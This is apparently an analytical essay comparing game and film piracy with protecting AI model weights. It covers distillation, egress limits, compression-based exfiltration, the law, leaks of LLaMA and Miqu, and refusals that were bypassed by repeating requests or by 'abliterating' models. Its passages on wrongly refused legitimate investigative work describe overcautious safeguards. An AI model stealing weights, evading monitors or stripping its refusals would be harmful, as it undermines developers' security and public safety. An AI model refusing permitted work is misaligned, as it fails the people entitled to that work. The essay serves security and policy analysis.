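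AI developers can do more to prevent copying than film owners, who could do nothing about a customer who recorded the screen at home. Every reply comes from the developer's own servers, and a distiller has to request millions of them. Anthropic bans accounts, asks some users for proof of identity, blocks suspicious requests and has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it. It estimates that newer safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, according to International Business Times UK. Anonymous sources quoted there claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but none of the three companies had confirmed this. If the claim is true, Anthropic's defences did little to protect the industry as a whole.

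### Guarding weights at home

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model itself, not the imitation that distillation produces, so a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers mainly has to keep them secret. RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report on how to do this and set out five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
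|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's main recommendations were to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people reach them, and give staff interfaces that let them use a model but not copy it. It also advised companies to guard against disloyal employees and hire outsiders to test their systems by attacking them. RAND warned that adequate security would take much more investment than companies seemed likely to make, and it expected the fifth level to take years and need help from government security agencies. At least one leading model had already leaked, according to the report.

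Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that companies can keep weights secure. Weights fill terabytes, so they are harder to steal than an algorithm, which an engineer can remember. Almost nobody needs to read the weights directly, so a company could limit how fast data leaves the data centre and allow only certain kinds of message out. He compares weights to nuclear weapons and to the secret keys behind internet commerce, both of which people have kept safe while still using them.

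A rough calculation suggests that a speed limit on outgoing data helps a good deal against a thief who has broken into one machine, but not much against one who controls the system that runs them all. A machine that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who hid a two-terabyte model in the machine's replies would need about 19 months to get it all out, by which time the model would probably be out of date. With a thousand such machines, the thief would need less than 14 hours.

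Brundage's comparisons are also a little generous. A secret key is tiny and can stay in one sealed device, but a popular model has to run on many chips in several data centres, some of which may belong to other companies. In 2025, he accepted that chips that keep weights encrypted during use were not yet ready for the largest models.

Brundage also takes the drawbacks of tight security seriously. He thinks no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that halved its research speed to protect its weights could lose more than it would from a theft. The attackers are also formidable. He cites the sabotage of Iran's uranium plant at Natanz with the Stuxnet program, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars, and notes that a company may already employ a spy. Most of the leaked films that Byers and colleagues examined had come from inside the industry,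 and the studios had far less reason than AI companies to expect foreign agents among their staff.

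## Did the law stop the copying?

Breaking into Valve's network was a crime, and copying a song or film without permission breaks copyright law in most countries. For more than twenty-five years, owners have tried to enforce such laws against the makers of cracking tools, the networks that carry copies, the users who download them and those users' internet providers.

### Toolmakers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, bans breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 121*). It also bans making or supplying tools for doing so. A tool is illegal if its main purpose is to break such a lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for breaking locks. The law makes exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every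 three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt groups of users from the ban on breaking locks, but not from the ban on supplying tools. The ban on tools probably matters more, since most users can't break a lock without one.

The film studios sued *2600*, the hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS on its website, under section 1201. The judge rejected the defence's argument that a lock as weak as CSS did not "effectively" control access to a film. Under section 1201 a lock is effective if, in normal use, a person needs the owner's authority to get at the work, for example through a licensed key. CSS met that test even though a teenager had easily broken it. In August 2000 the judge ordered the magazine to take the program down and stop linking to sites that offered it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

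DeCSS remained easy to find. Hundreds of other sites had copies, and protesters printed the code on T-shirts. Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen, but by general accounts two courts acquitted him in 2003 because he had bought the discs he was unlocking. But Section 1201 kept such tools out of ordinary American shops. The Missouri company 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, closed in 2004 after losing to the film studios in court. SlySoft, in Antigua, reportedly stayed in business until 2016.

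### Networks

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs directly from each other's computers, but its own servers held the index of who had what, which made it easier to sue successfully. An appeals court ruled against it in 2001, and it shut down that summer. Grokster and similar programs worked without a central index, so the companies behind them argued that they could not control what users did. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that a company that distributes a tool to promote illegal copying is liable for the copying, even if the tool also has lawful uses. Grokster closed a few months later. By then many users had moved to BitTorrent, a method of sharing files that no single company runs.

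Megaupload was a more useful target for the owners because it stored the files themselves. It held over 25 petabytes, mostly pirated, when American authorities shut it down in January 2012. *Gone in 60 Seconds* (Danaher and Smith, 2014) compared countries where many people had used Megaupload with countries where few had. Film sales rose more in the first group, which suggests that the shutdown raised them. Over about 18 weeks, two studios' digital revenues were 6.5% to 8.5% higher than they would otherwise have been. Another study found that cinema takings rose for big films and fell for small ones, which fits Zhang's finding that obscure albums gain most from sharing.

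German police had closed another popular site, Kino.to, in 2011, with much less effect. Kino.to offered only links to films stored elsewhere. People went to other pirate sites, new link sites appeared, and legal viewing did not increase. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* that this difference between linking to films and storing them explains why studies of enforcement disagree. A new link site is cheap to build, but replacing 25 petabytes of films is expensive. For a single file of a few terabytes, replacing a lost host would cost little.

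### Users

American record companies sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 people between 2003 and 2008, by general accounts, and most settled for a few thousand dollars. In 2006 about 10 million people were using the main file-sharing networks at any one time. Even if only 10 million people had ever used them, settlements of $3,500 would have averaged about $12 per user over the five years. The publicity had some effect. Danaher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found people shared fewer files after the threats, although most of the songs stayed available.

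Sweden gives the clearest measurement of how long such a scare lasts. In April 2009 a new law made file sharers more likely to be caught. Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had not changed their laws. They estimated that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. After that, the effect almost disappeared. They think this was probably because enforcement was weak, and people went back to copying when they saw that little had happened to anyone.

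France passed a law in May 2009 under which file sharers received two warnings and then risked a penalty, such as losing their internet connection, for a third offence. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared iTunes sales in France with sales in other European countries. French sales rose by about 25% as people became aware of the law. The government dropped disconnection as a penalty in 2013, after reportedly disconnecting hardly anyone. The effect may be limited to products that a download replaces closely, since a later study of warning schemes in six countries found no increase in cinema takings.

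### Internet providers

Courts in several countries have ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocking in the United Kingdom, where the orders covered six providers with 98% of the market. Their data came from a company that had installed software on volunteers' PCs to record the sites they visited. The sample for the 2014 round was 24,620 people.

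The table shows average monthly visits by the heaviest users of the blocked sites, in the three months before and after each round.

| Round | Blocked sites | Other pirate sites | Paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012, The Pirate Bay only | 231 → 12 | 96 → 115 | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| November 2013, 19 sites | 52 → 5 | 15 → 9 | 3.9 → 6.8 |
| November 2014, 53 sites | 85 → 16 | 179 → 62 | 1.0 → 3.2 |

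Every round of blocking kept most people off the blocked sites. When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its heaviest users visited other pirate sites more often. After the larger rounds, they used other pirate sites less and paid sites more. Danaher and colleagues suggest that most pirates know of a second site but not many more, and that finding and learning to trust a new one takes effort.

The raw figures exaggerate the gain, because paid streaming was growing anyway and the top group in 2014 contained only 122 people. Danaher and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites over the same months and estimated that the larger rounds of blocking increased visits to paid sites by 7% to 12%. For someone who made two and a half visits a month, a 10% increase means one extra visit every four months. The data also end three months after each round, so we can't tell from them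 whether the gain lasted. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports similar results from a newer study by some of the same researchers, whose centre receives film industry funding. One of them, Brett Danaher, says the arrangement guarantees his right to publish regardless of what the studios think.

American record companies wanted internet providers to cut off customers who kept copying. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Cox Communications, which has about six million subscribers, knows which account is using an internet address but not which person, and knows little about what they are doing. Sony and other companies hired MarkMonitor to track copying, then sued Cox for continuing to serve people it knew were infringing. Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* that a jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019 for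 more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Mann, in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, explains that a provider is liable for its users' copying only if it intended them to use the service for that. A provider shows this intent by encouraging the copying or by selling a service tailored to infringement, as Grokster did. Knowing about the copying is not enough. All nine justices agreed on the outcome, though two wanted to leave more room for suing a provider that actively helps. Copyright owners can still sue the people who copy, but Mann notes that those people are much harder to find than Cox.

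### Firms that had something to lose

The law worked best against businesses, because a business has money, an address and employees who may report it. Licences for expensive business software usually let the seller audit the customer's use and charge for any unpaid copies. BSA, the trade association that estimated piracy rates, offered rewards to employees who reported their employers.

A company can face a large licensing bill even when nobody has cracked any software. In 2017 an English court ruled that Diageo, the drinks company, owed the German software firm SAP extra fees because its sales staff and customers had been using SAP's system through another program. SAP reportedly claimed more than £54 million. The risk of such a bill gives companies a strong reason to check their licences before an audit. This probably helps explain why unlicensed software was so much rarer in the United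 States than in China, although incomes and prices also differed.

### Does anyone own the weights?

Nearly all these cases relied on copyright, and model weights may not qualify for it. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think weights probably don't. American copyright protects only what a human author creates. A developer chooses the data and the training method, but the training process sets the value of each weight. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

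The law on ordinary software suggests an argument for copyright in weights. An American court held in 1983 that copying a compiled program infringes copyright even though the file is only 1s and 0s, and anyone who copies weights also copies the whole file exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiled program is a translation of code that programmers wrote by hand, whereas nobody wrote the weights. A developer could answer that its staff shape a model deliberately, for instance by choosing examples that give it a particular style. Henderson and Lemley consider that influence too indirect, much like giving instructions to a commissioned artist. Meta has asserted copyright in its weights in takedown notices, but these don't settle whether the claim is valid.

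Developers could also claim the weights as a compilation of their training data. But they took most of the data from the web, and American law protects a compilation only if somebody selected or arranged the contents creatively. The claim would also be risky, because authors who sue AI companies often say the models contain copies of their work. The European Union has a separate database right that protects investment, and the Wolters Kluwer post discusses whether it could cover weights. Patents are unlikely to help either. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, concludes that in the United States trade secret law and contracts protect weights in practice.

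If weights have no copyright, section 1201 may not protect them either, because it covers only locks on "a work protected under this title", meaning the copyright statute. An engineer who decrypts the weights inside a phone app might then not violate the section. A developer could encrypt the weights together with some copyrighted code and argue that the lock protects the code, but American courts have been wary of similar arguments. In 2004 an appeals court threw out an order that Lexmark had won under section 1201 against a company whose chips let rival toner cartridges work in Lexmark printers.

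### Secrets and promises

Trade secret law can cover weights even if they have no human author. It protects information that is valuable because others don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains that an owner who discloses the information without a confidentiality agreement generally loses protection. If the information gets out through hacking or a broken contract, the owner may still be able to restrict its use or claim damages.

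Weights that stay on the developer's servers can be a trade secret, but published weights can't. Locked weights on customers' devices have weaker legal protection, because American law generally allows people to take apart a product they have lawfully bought. A leak can also spread too far for a court to undo. The group that licensed CSS brought a trade secret case in California against people who had posted DeCSS, but lost on appeal in 2004, partly because the program had spread so widely that its contents were probably no longer secret.

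Contracts fill some of the gap. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) argues that companies now control what their models have learned mainly through contracts, since copyright doesn't cover it. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns businesses that some open-weight licences forbid using the model or its outputs to develop a competing one, and that others require anyone who adapts the model to publish the result on the same terms. A recent lawsuit shows why owners fall back on contracts. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, accused a competitor of using carefully worded prompts to extract the system's confidential instructions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* reports that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, while its breach of contract claim survived an attempt to have it dismissed.

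A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ann accepts a licence, downloads the weights and posts them without the terms, and Bob downloads her copy. If copyright covered the weights, the developer could sue both of them. With only a contract, it can sue Ann but not Bob. Henderson and Lemley say that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Open-source licences have the same weakness. They normally work by withdrawing permission to copy from anyone who breaks the terms, but nobody needs that permission if there is no copyright.

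Even a claim against Ann could fail. Federal copyright law overrides some contract claims under state law, and American courts disagree about which ones. A term that bans competing with the developer is more likely to fail than one that bans fraud or impersonation. Developers also have a reason not to sue over their terms. Many trained their models on websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that such terms are binding could be used against them. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, though some had suspended accounts.

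### The Composer 2 dispute

A dispute in March 2026 shows how much a licence can achieve without a lawsuit. Cursor, an American company that makes a popular tool for programmers, launched the coding model Composer 2 on 19 March. Users soon noticed an internal model name that included "kimi-k2p5", a reference to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed the connection and said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base model, with the rest going into Cursor's own training.

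Kimi K2.5's licence allows almost any use, with an unusual condition. According to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor's reported revenue was about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold, and critics accused the company of breaking the licence.

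Moonshot did not join them. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership. Neither company has published the agreement, so outsiders can't tell whether it replaced the display condition. No court considered whether the condition was enforceable. The companies kept working on the same basis, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the next version, also builds on Kimi K2.5.

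Cursor had customers, investors and a reputation to protect, so it had good reason to come to terms with Moonshot, however a judge might have ruled on the copyright. But people found out where Cursor's model came from only because Cursor had left the original name in place, and a company that wanted to hide the source would have removed it.

### States and strangers

Criminal law covers theft better than copying. American law makes it a crime to steal trade secrets, with heavier penalties if the thief acts for a foreign government, and a separate crime to break into a company's computers. Prosecutors can use these laws against an employee who lives in the country. A jury reportedly convicted Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, in January 2026.

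Foreign officials are much harder to bring to court. In 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into American companies, and reportedly none has stood trial. Export law mostly restrains the owner of the weights. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, with an exemption for published weights. It dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Such a rule can stop a developer from placing weights in a data centre abroad, but it is unlikely to deter a spy who is already breaking the law.

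Governments can put some pressure on a foreign company that wants customers abroad by banning its products or stopping their own cloud companies from hosting its models. These measures could reduce the income from a stolen model without stopping a foreign government, or a company that sells only in its home market, from using it. The owner would also have to show where the model came from, which is difficult if the thief has trained it further and changed its name.

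An anonymous user of leaked weights may be harder to reach than the file sharers of 2003. Record companies found the file sharers because they offered songs to strangers and their internet addresses were visible. Someone who downloads the weights once and runs them at home gives a firm like MarkMonitor almost nothing to track. Even if the developer found that person, it might have no claim, because copyright might not cover the weights, the leak might have ended their secrecy, and the user never agreed to a licence.

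## How does a large model differ from a game or a film as something to copy?

A stranger who downloads leaked weights is hard to sue but still needs a machine that can run them. A film plays on a phone and a cracked game runs on an ordinary PC, while the largest models need equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Models also differ from games and films in size, how many people hold them, how fast they lose their value and what a copier can do with them. Some of these differences make exclusivity easier to keep, and others make it harder.

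### Sending a terabyte

Mistral (2026), a French developer, gives its open-weight model Mistral Large 4 a total of 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each they fill about 1.05 terabytes. The time to send them is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

1.05 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,400 seconds

That takes 2 hours and 20 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second. Many people run models at half a byte per parameter, which loses a little accuracy and halves the transfer time. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July 2026, is larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

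| File | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film on DVD | 4.7 GB | 38 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Large PC game | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, half a byte per parameter | 525 GB | 1 hour 10 minutes | 11 hours 40 minutes |
| Mistral Large 4, one byte per parameter | 1,050 GB | 2 hours 20 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes |
| Kimi K3, one byte per parameter | 2,800 GB | 6 hours 13 minutes | 2 days 14 hours |

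Once a model's weights are public, their size does little to prevent copying. Someone with a fast connection can download Kimi K3 in about six hours, roughly as long as it took to swap a film in the days of DeCSS.

A file's large size is more useful to an owner who has not distributed it, because it makes theft easier to detect. A developer that sells access to a model sends out mostly text, so a terabyte leaving its data centre is a sign that something has gone wrong. A game shop can't rely on this signal because it sends the whole game to every customer, and a hundred gigabytes leaving its servers is an ordinary sale.

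### Limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The security system can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic called these controls preliminary. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to get the weights out before being noticed. It also found that to set the limits, it had to learn what data was leaving its systems.

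Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing how the thief got in. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The developer can't set the limit to zero, because replies have to reach customers. The rough calculation for Brundage's proposal showed that a limit on each machine does little if the thief controls a thousand of them, so the limit has to cover the whole data centre.

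Compression is the other weakness. A thief doesn't need the weights in the form in which the developer stores them, only a version that works nearly as well. The time needed is

days = size of the weights ÷ (compression × amount smuggled out per day)

If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − p) raised to the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this to a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with weights that start at two bytes each, using illustrative figures of 10 gigabytes stolen per day and a p of 1%.

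| Compression | Size | Days needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,100 GB | 210 | 12% |
| 2 times | 1,050 GB | 105 | 35% |
| 4 times | 525 GB | 53 | 59% |
| 16 times | 131 GB | 13 | 88% |

Companies routinely compress models by two to four times to make them cheaper to run. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief could compress a model much further. Companies want to run the compressed version directly, but a thief can repair the damage afterwards with some extra training. The researchers estimate that compression of 16 to 100 times is possible, which would shorten a theft from months to days.

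The evidence for the higher figures is thin. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about a sixteenth of its size, and after retraining, its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. They compressed a model with 7 billion parameters to about a tenth of its size and retrained it on much less text. It scored 48.5%, while by general accounts the original scores about 70%. For larger models, they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the models worked after retraining. The match improved with size, so the largest models may well compress better than the small ones, but nobody has shown this for a model with a trillion parameters.

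Defenders can use compression too. Rinberg and colleagues losslessly compressed the text of chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size, so a developer could serve the same customers under a much tighter limit on outgoing data. That would offset most, but not all, of the advantage a thief gains by compressing the weights 16-fold.

They also tested a more drastic design, in which the strongest model never sends text. A weaker model writes the reply and asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the protected system. The weaker model could then solve 23% to 72% of the problems that previously only the stronger one could solve on easier tests, and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, most of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. A customer who pays for the best model would still lose much of what it can do.

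Limits on network traffic also don't stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive. They work best against outsiders, and they work only while the owner holds every copy.

### What it costs to run a copy

A model runs fast only if all its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculating. Chips with 80 gigabytes each, which data centres have bought in large numbers, give the following minimum for Mistral Large 4:

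1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, so 14 chips at one byte per parameter

525 ÷ 80 = 6.6, so 7 chips at half a byte

The model also needs memory to keep track of each conversation, so an operator would probably use two standard eight-chip machines, or one if each parameter is stored in half a byte. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each token. This greatly reduces calculation but saves hardly any memory, because the next token may need different parameters. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so four would hold the model at one byte per parameter and two at half a byte.

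Chip prices change quickly and vary by deal. Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 reportedly cost about $25,000 to $40,000 in 2024 and 2025, and rented for about $2 to $4 an hour. At $30,000 each, 14 of them cost $420,000 and seven cost $210,000, not counting the rest of the machine. At $3 an hour, 14 rent for about $30,000 a month and seven for about $15,000. Late 2026 prices may be quite different, but they would have to fall enormously before an ordinary household could afford to run such a model. A good gaming card has 16 to 32 gigabytes of memory, so even at half a byte per parameter the model would fill 17 of the 32-gigabyte cards.

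The people Muffett mentions, who run a 671-billion-parameter model on cheap PCs, do so by keeping the weights in the PC's ordinary memory. This makes replies slow, which may be fine for a hobbyist but not for a business with many users. Most people who run a model at home choose a small one. Tom's Hardware gives two models that fit on a home machine a score of 20 on a widely used index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model scores 47 and the best closed one scores 65.

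Users don't have to own the chips, though. Hosting companies run open-weight models for anyone and spread the cost over many customers. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens its model writes, or around 750,000 words. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one long run in its hacking tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

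A pirate could sell replies from a stolen closed model without giving customers the file. Game pirates didn't need such a service because their customers could run the copy themselves. A service that sells replies needs a payment system and an address that customers can find, so the model's owner could attack it much as copyright owners attacked Napster and Megaupload. A company or government that ran the copy only for its own staff would be much harder to notice.

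Running costs therefore change who copies. Few of the customers who copied games and films would spend $15,000 a month on chips to run a stolen model, but that sum is small for a rival company or a foreign government. The cost protects subscription income quite well but hardly slows the copiers developers fear most.

### Fewer people hold the file

Millions of buyers may have a copy of a game, but only the developer and its cloud companies have a copy of a closed model. Exclusivity is far easier to keep with so few holders, as the earlier calculations for fifty and a million buyers showed.

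Large models have few holders but many copies. A developer that served a model on 100,000 chips, with 14 chips to a copy, would be running about 7,000 copies, probably in several data centres managed by several companies. RAND points out that a commercial model has to stay online for customers, so its owner can't disconnect it as one might disconnect a computer that holds military secrets. A thief needs only one of those copies, along with the architecture. RAND considers the architecture easier to steal, since many engineers know it and it might be possible to work it out from the structure of the weights.

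### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A film can earn money for decades, while a game earns most of its revenue within about twelve weeks. A model also loses commercial value quickly, but mainly because other developers catch up, including some who give their weights away. A stolen model is worth much less once a free one does the same job.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Researchers measure this lag as the time since a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a set of tests. Raschka (2026) did this for releases up to 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days earlier. No better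 open-weight model appeared over the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are longer, especially for hacking. AISI put the lag on its hacking tests at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding of six to seven months on similar skills in October 2026. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag measured by the US government's testing centre.

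| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | Tested April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 only | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
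| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The short lags may make open-weight models look better than they are, because a developer can train a model to do well on a public test. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that the company behind the index Tom's Hardware quotes rebuilt it in November to make this harder. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 against 65 on that index, which looks like a wider gap than its 337 against 368 on the index Raschka used, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

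A model can also match another's test scores without being able to do the same work. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release by Raschka's measure, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, released in mid-2026, can do many of the programming jobs that built Anthropic's revenue.

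The lag gives a simple estimate of how long a theft pays off:

months ahead of free models = L − a

Here L is the lag, and a is the model's age in months when the thief gets it, counted from its public release. If the thief gets it before release, a is negative.

| When the thief gets the model | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 7 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 6 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| On release day | 3 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
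| 3 months after release | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The nine-month column is there because Tom's Hardware reported in late November that the lag might grow that long. It said this was because American rules had made it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips and American developers had become better at blocking distillation. If that is right, a developer that stops distillation also makes its own weights more worth stealing, since it would take longer for anyone to get an equivalent model for free.

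With a lag of four months, a developer needs to keep a new model's weights secret for about as long as a game publisher needs its copy protection to last. This makes exclusivity easier to keep, because an owner who protects a file for four months keeps most of its commercial value. Four months is too short for a model that the developer is using privately, perhaps to help build the next one, because outsiders can't tell how far ahead it is. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the scores on his chart earlier with unreleased models.

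The estimate also covers only commercial value. A stolen model that can break into computer networks stays just as capable when a better model appears, and it becomes less dangerous only as the people who run those networks fix the weaknesses it can find. AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have before anyone can download similar hacking skills without the safeguards, and four months is a short time to make those repairs.

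### Using a model without its owner

A copied game usually gets no updates and can't use the publisher's online services. A copied model gets no updates either, and it comes without the programming tools and apps that the developer built around it. It has no information about events after its training unless the user provides some. A copy therefore becomes less useful over time.

Some of the developer's controls also stay behind when weights are stolen. Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to read requests and replies and block those that could help somebody make weapons. These run on Anthropic's servers and are not part of the weights, so they would not restrict a thief who took only the weights. The training that teaches a model to refuse is part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can often undo it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation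 and can lack oversight* found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", a word for models altered to stop refusing requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers did not need to alter it and just repeated the request until it agreed.

A cracked game is roughly the same as the one on sale, but a stolen model can be altered to do things its owner refuses to sell to anyone, which makes the copy better than the original for some users. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's investigators turned to open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged their work as an attack. Criminals would also value a model without those safeguards.

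Someone with a copy of a model's weights can also keep building on it, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. A rival with stolen weights could keep improving its model in secret, without updates from the owner. Someone who cracks a game can fix its faults or add a level, but would still have to make the sequel almost from scratch.

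## What happened when model weights got out?

Three times between 2022 and 2024, someone posted online the weights of a model that its developer was trying to keep private or share with only a select group. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, but these are the cases that outsiders can trace from the leak to what people did with the copies.

### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

On 6 October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a small American subscription service that had begun selling AI-generated pictures in the style of Japanese animation only a few days earlier. Until then, only the company had the model weights. By most accounts, the intruders took several image models along with source code, and more than 50 gigabytes of files were on BitTorrent within a day or two. At one gigabit per second, 50 gigabytes takes about seven minutes to download. The company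 confirmed the break-in. Hobbyists soon worked out the settings that made the leaked copy draw nearly the same pictures as the paid service.

They could do this quickly because NovelAI had made its model by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose weights the developer Stability AI had published that August. Thousands of people already had free software for running Stable Diffusion on a gaming PC, and NovelAI's leaked weights worked in it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, Stable Diffusion had also reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, before its release date. That leak probably did Stability AI little harm, since it was about to give the weights away.

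On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that about a week later a 4chan user posted a BitTorrent link to the entire package. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, but everyone Meta approved received the same unencrypted files, so any of them could have done it. The models had 118 billion parameters in total, or 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, which takes about half an hour to download at one gigabit per second. LLaMA did better than OpenAI's GPT-3 on a set of 20 tests, so many people wanted it.

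By general accounts, Meta went on approving researchers and sent takedown notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, which removed some copies and links. The BitTorrent copies stayed up. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA on a laptop. A few days later, Stanford researchers announced that they had fine-tuned the same model to follow instructions for less than $600.

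The third model, Miqu, came from Mistral. The Decoder reported that an unknown user uploaded it to Hugging Face in late January 2024 and that somebody posted the link on 4chan the same day. In most early user tests, it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. VentureBeat quotes his explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few selected customers.

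The leaked copy was quantised (compressed to fewer bits per weight) and watermarked, though Mensch didn't say whether he had used the watermark to identify the customer. Mistral reportedly did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file, and Mensch only joked that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit. Hobbyists converted the weights back into the format used for training, then fine-tuned them and merged them with other models.

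### Break-ins since 2025

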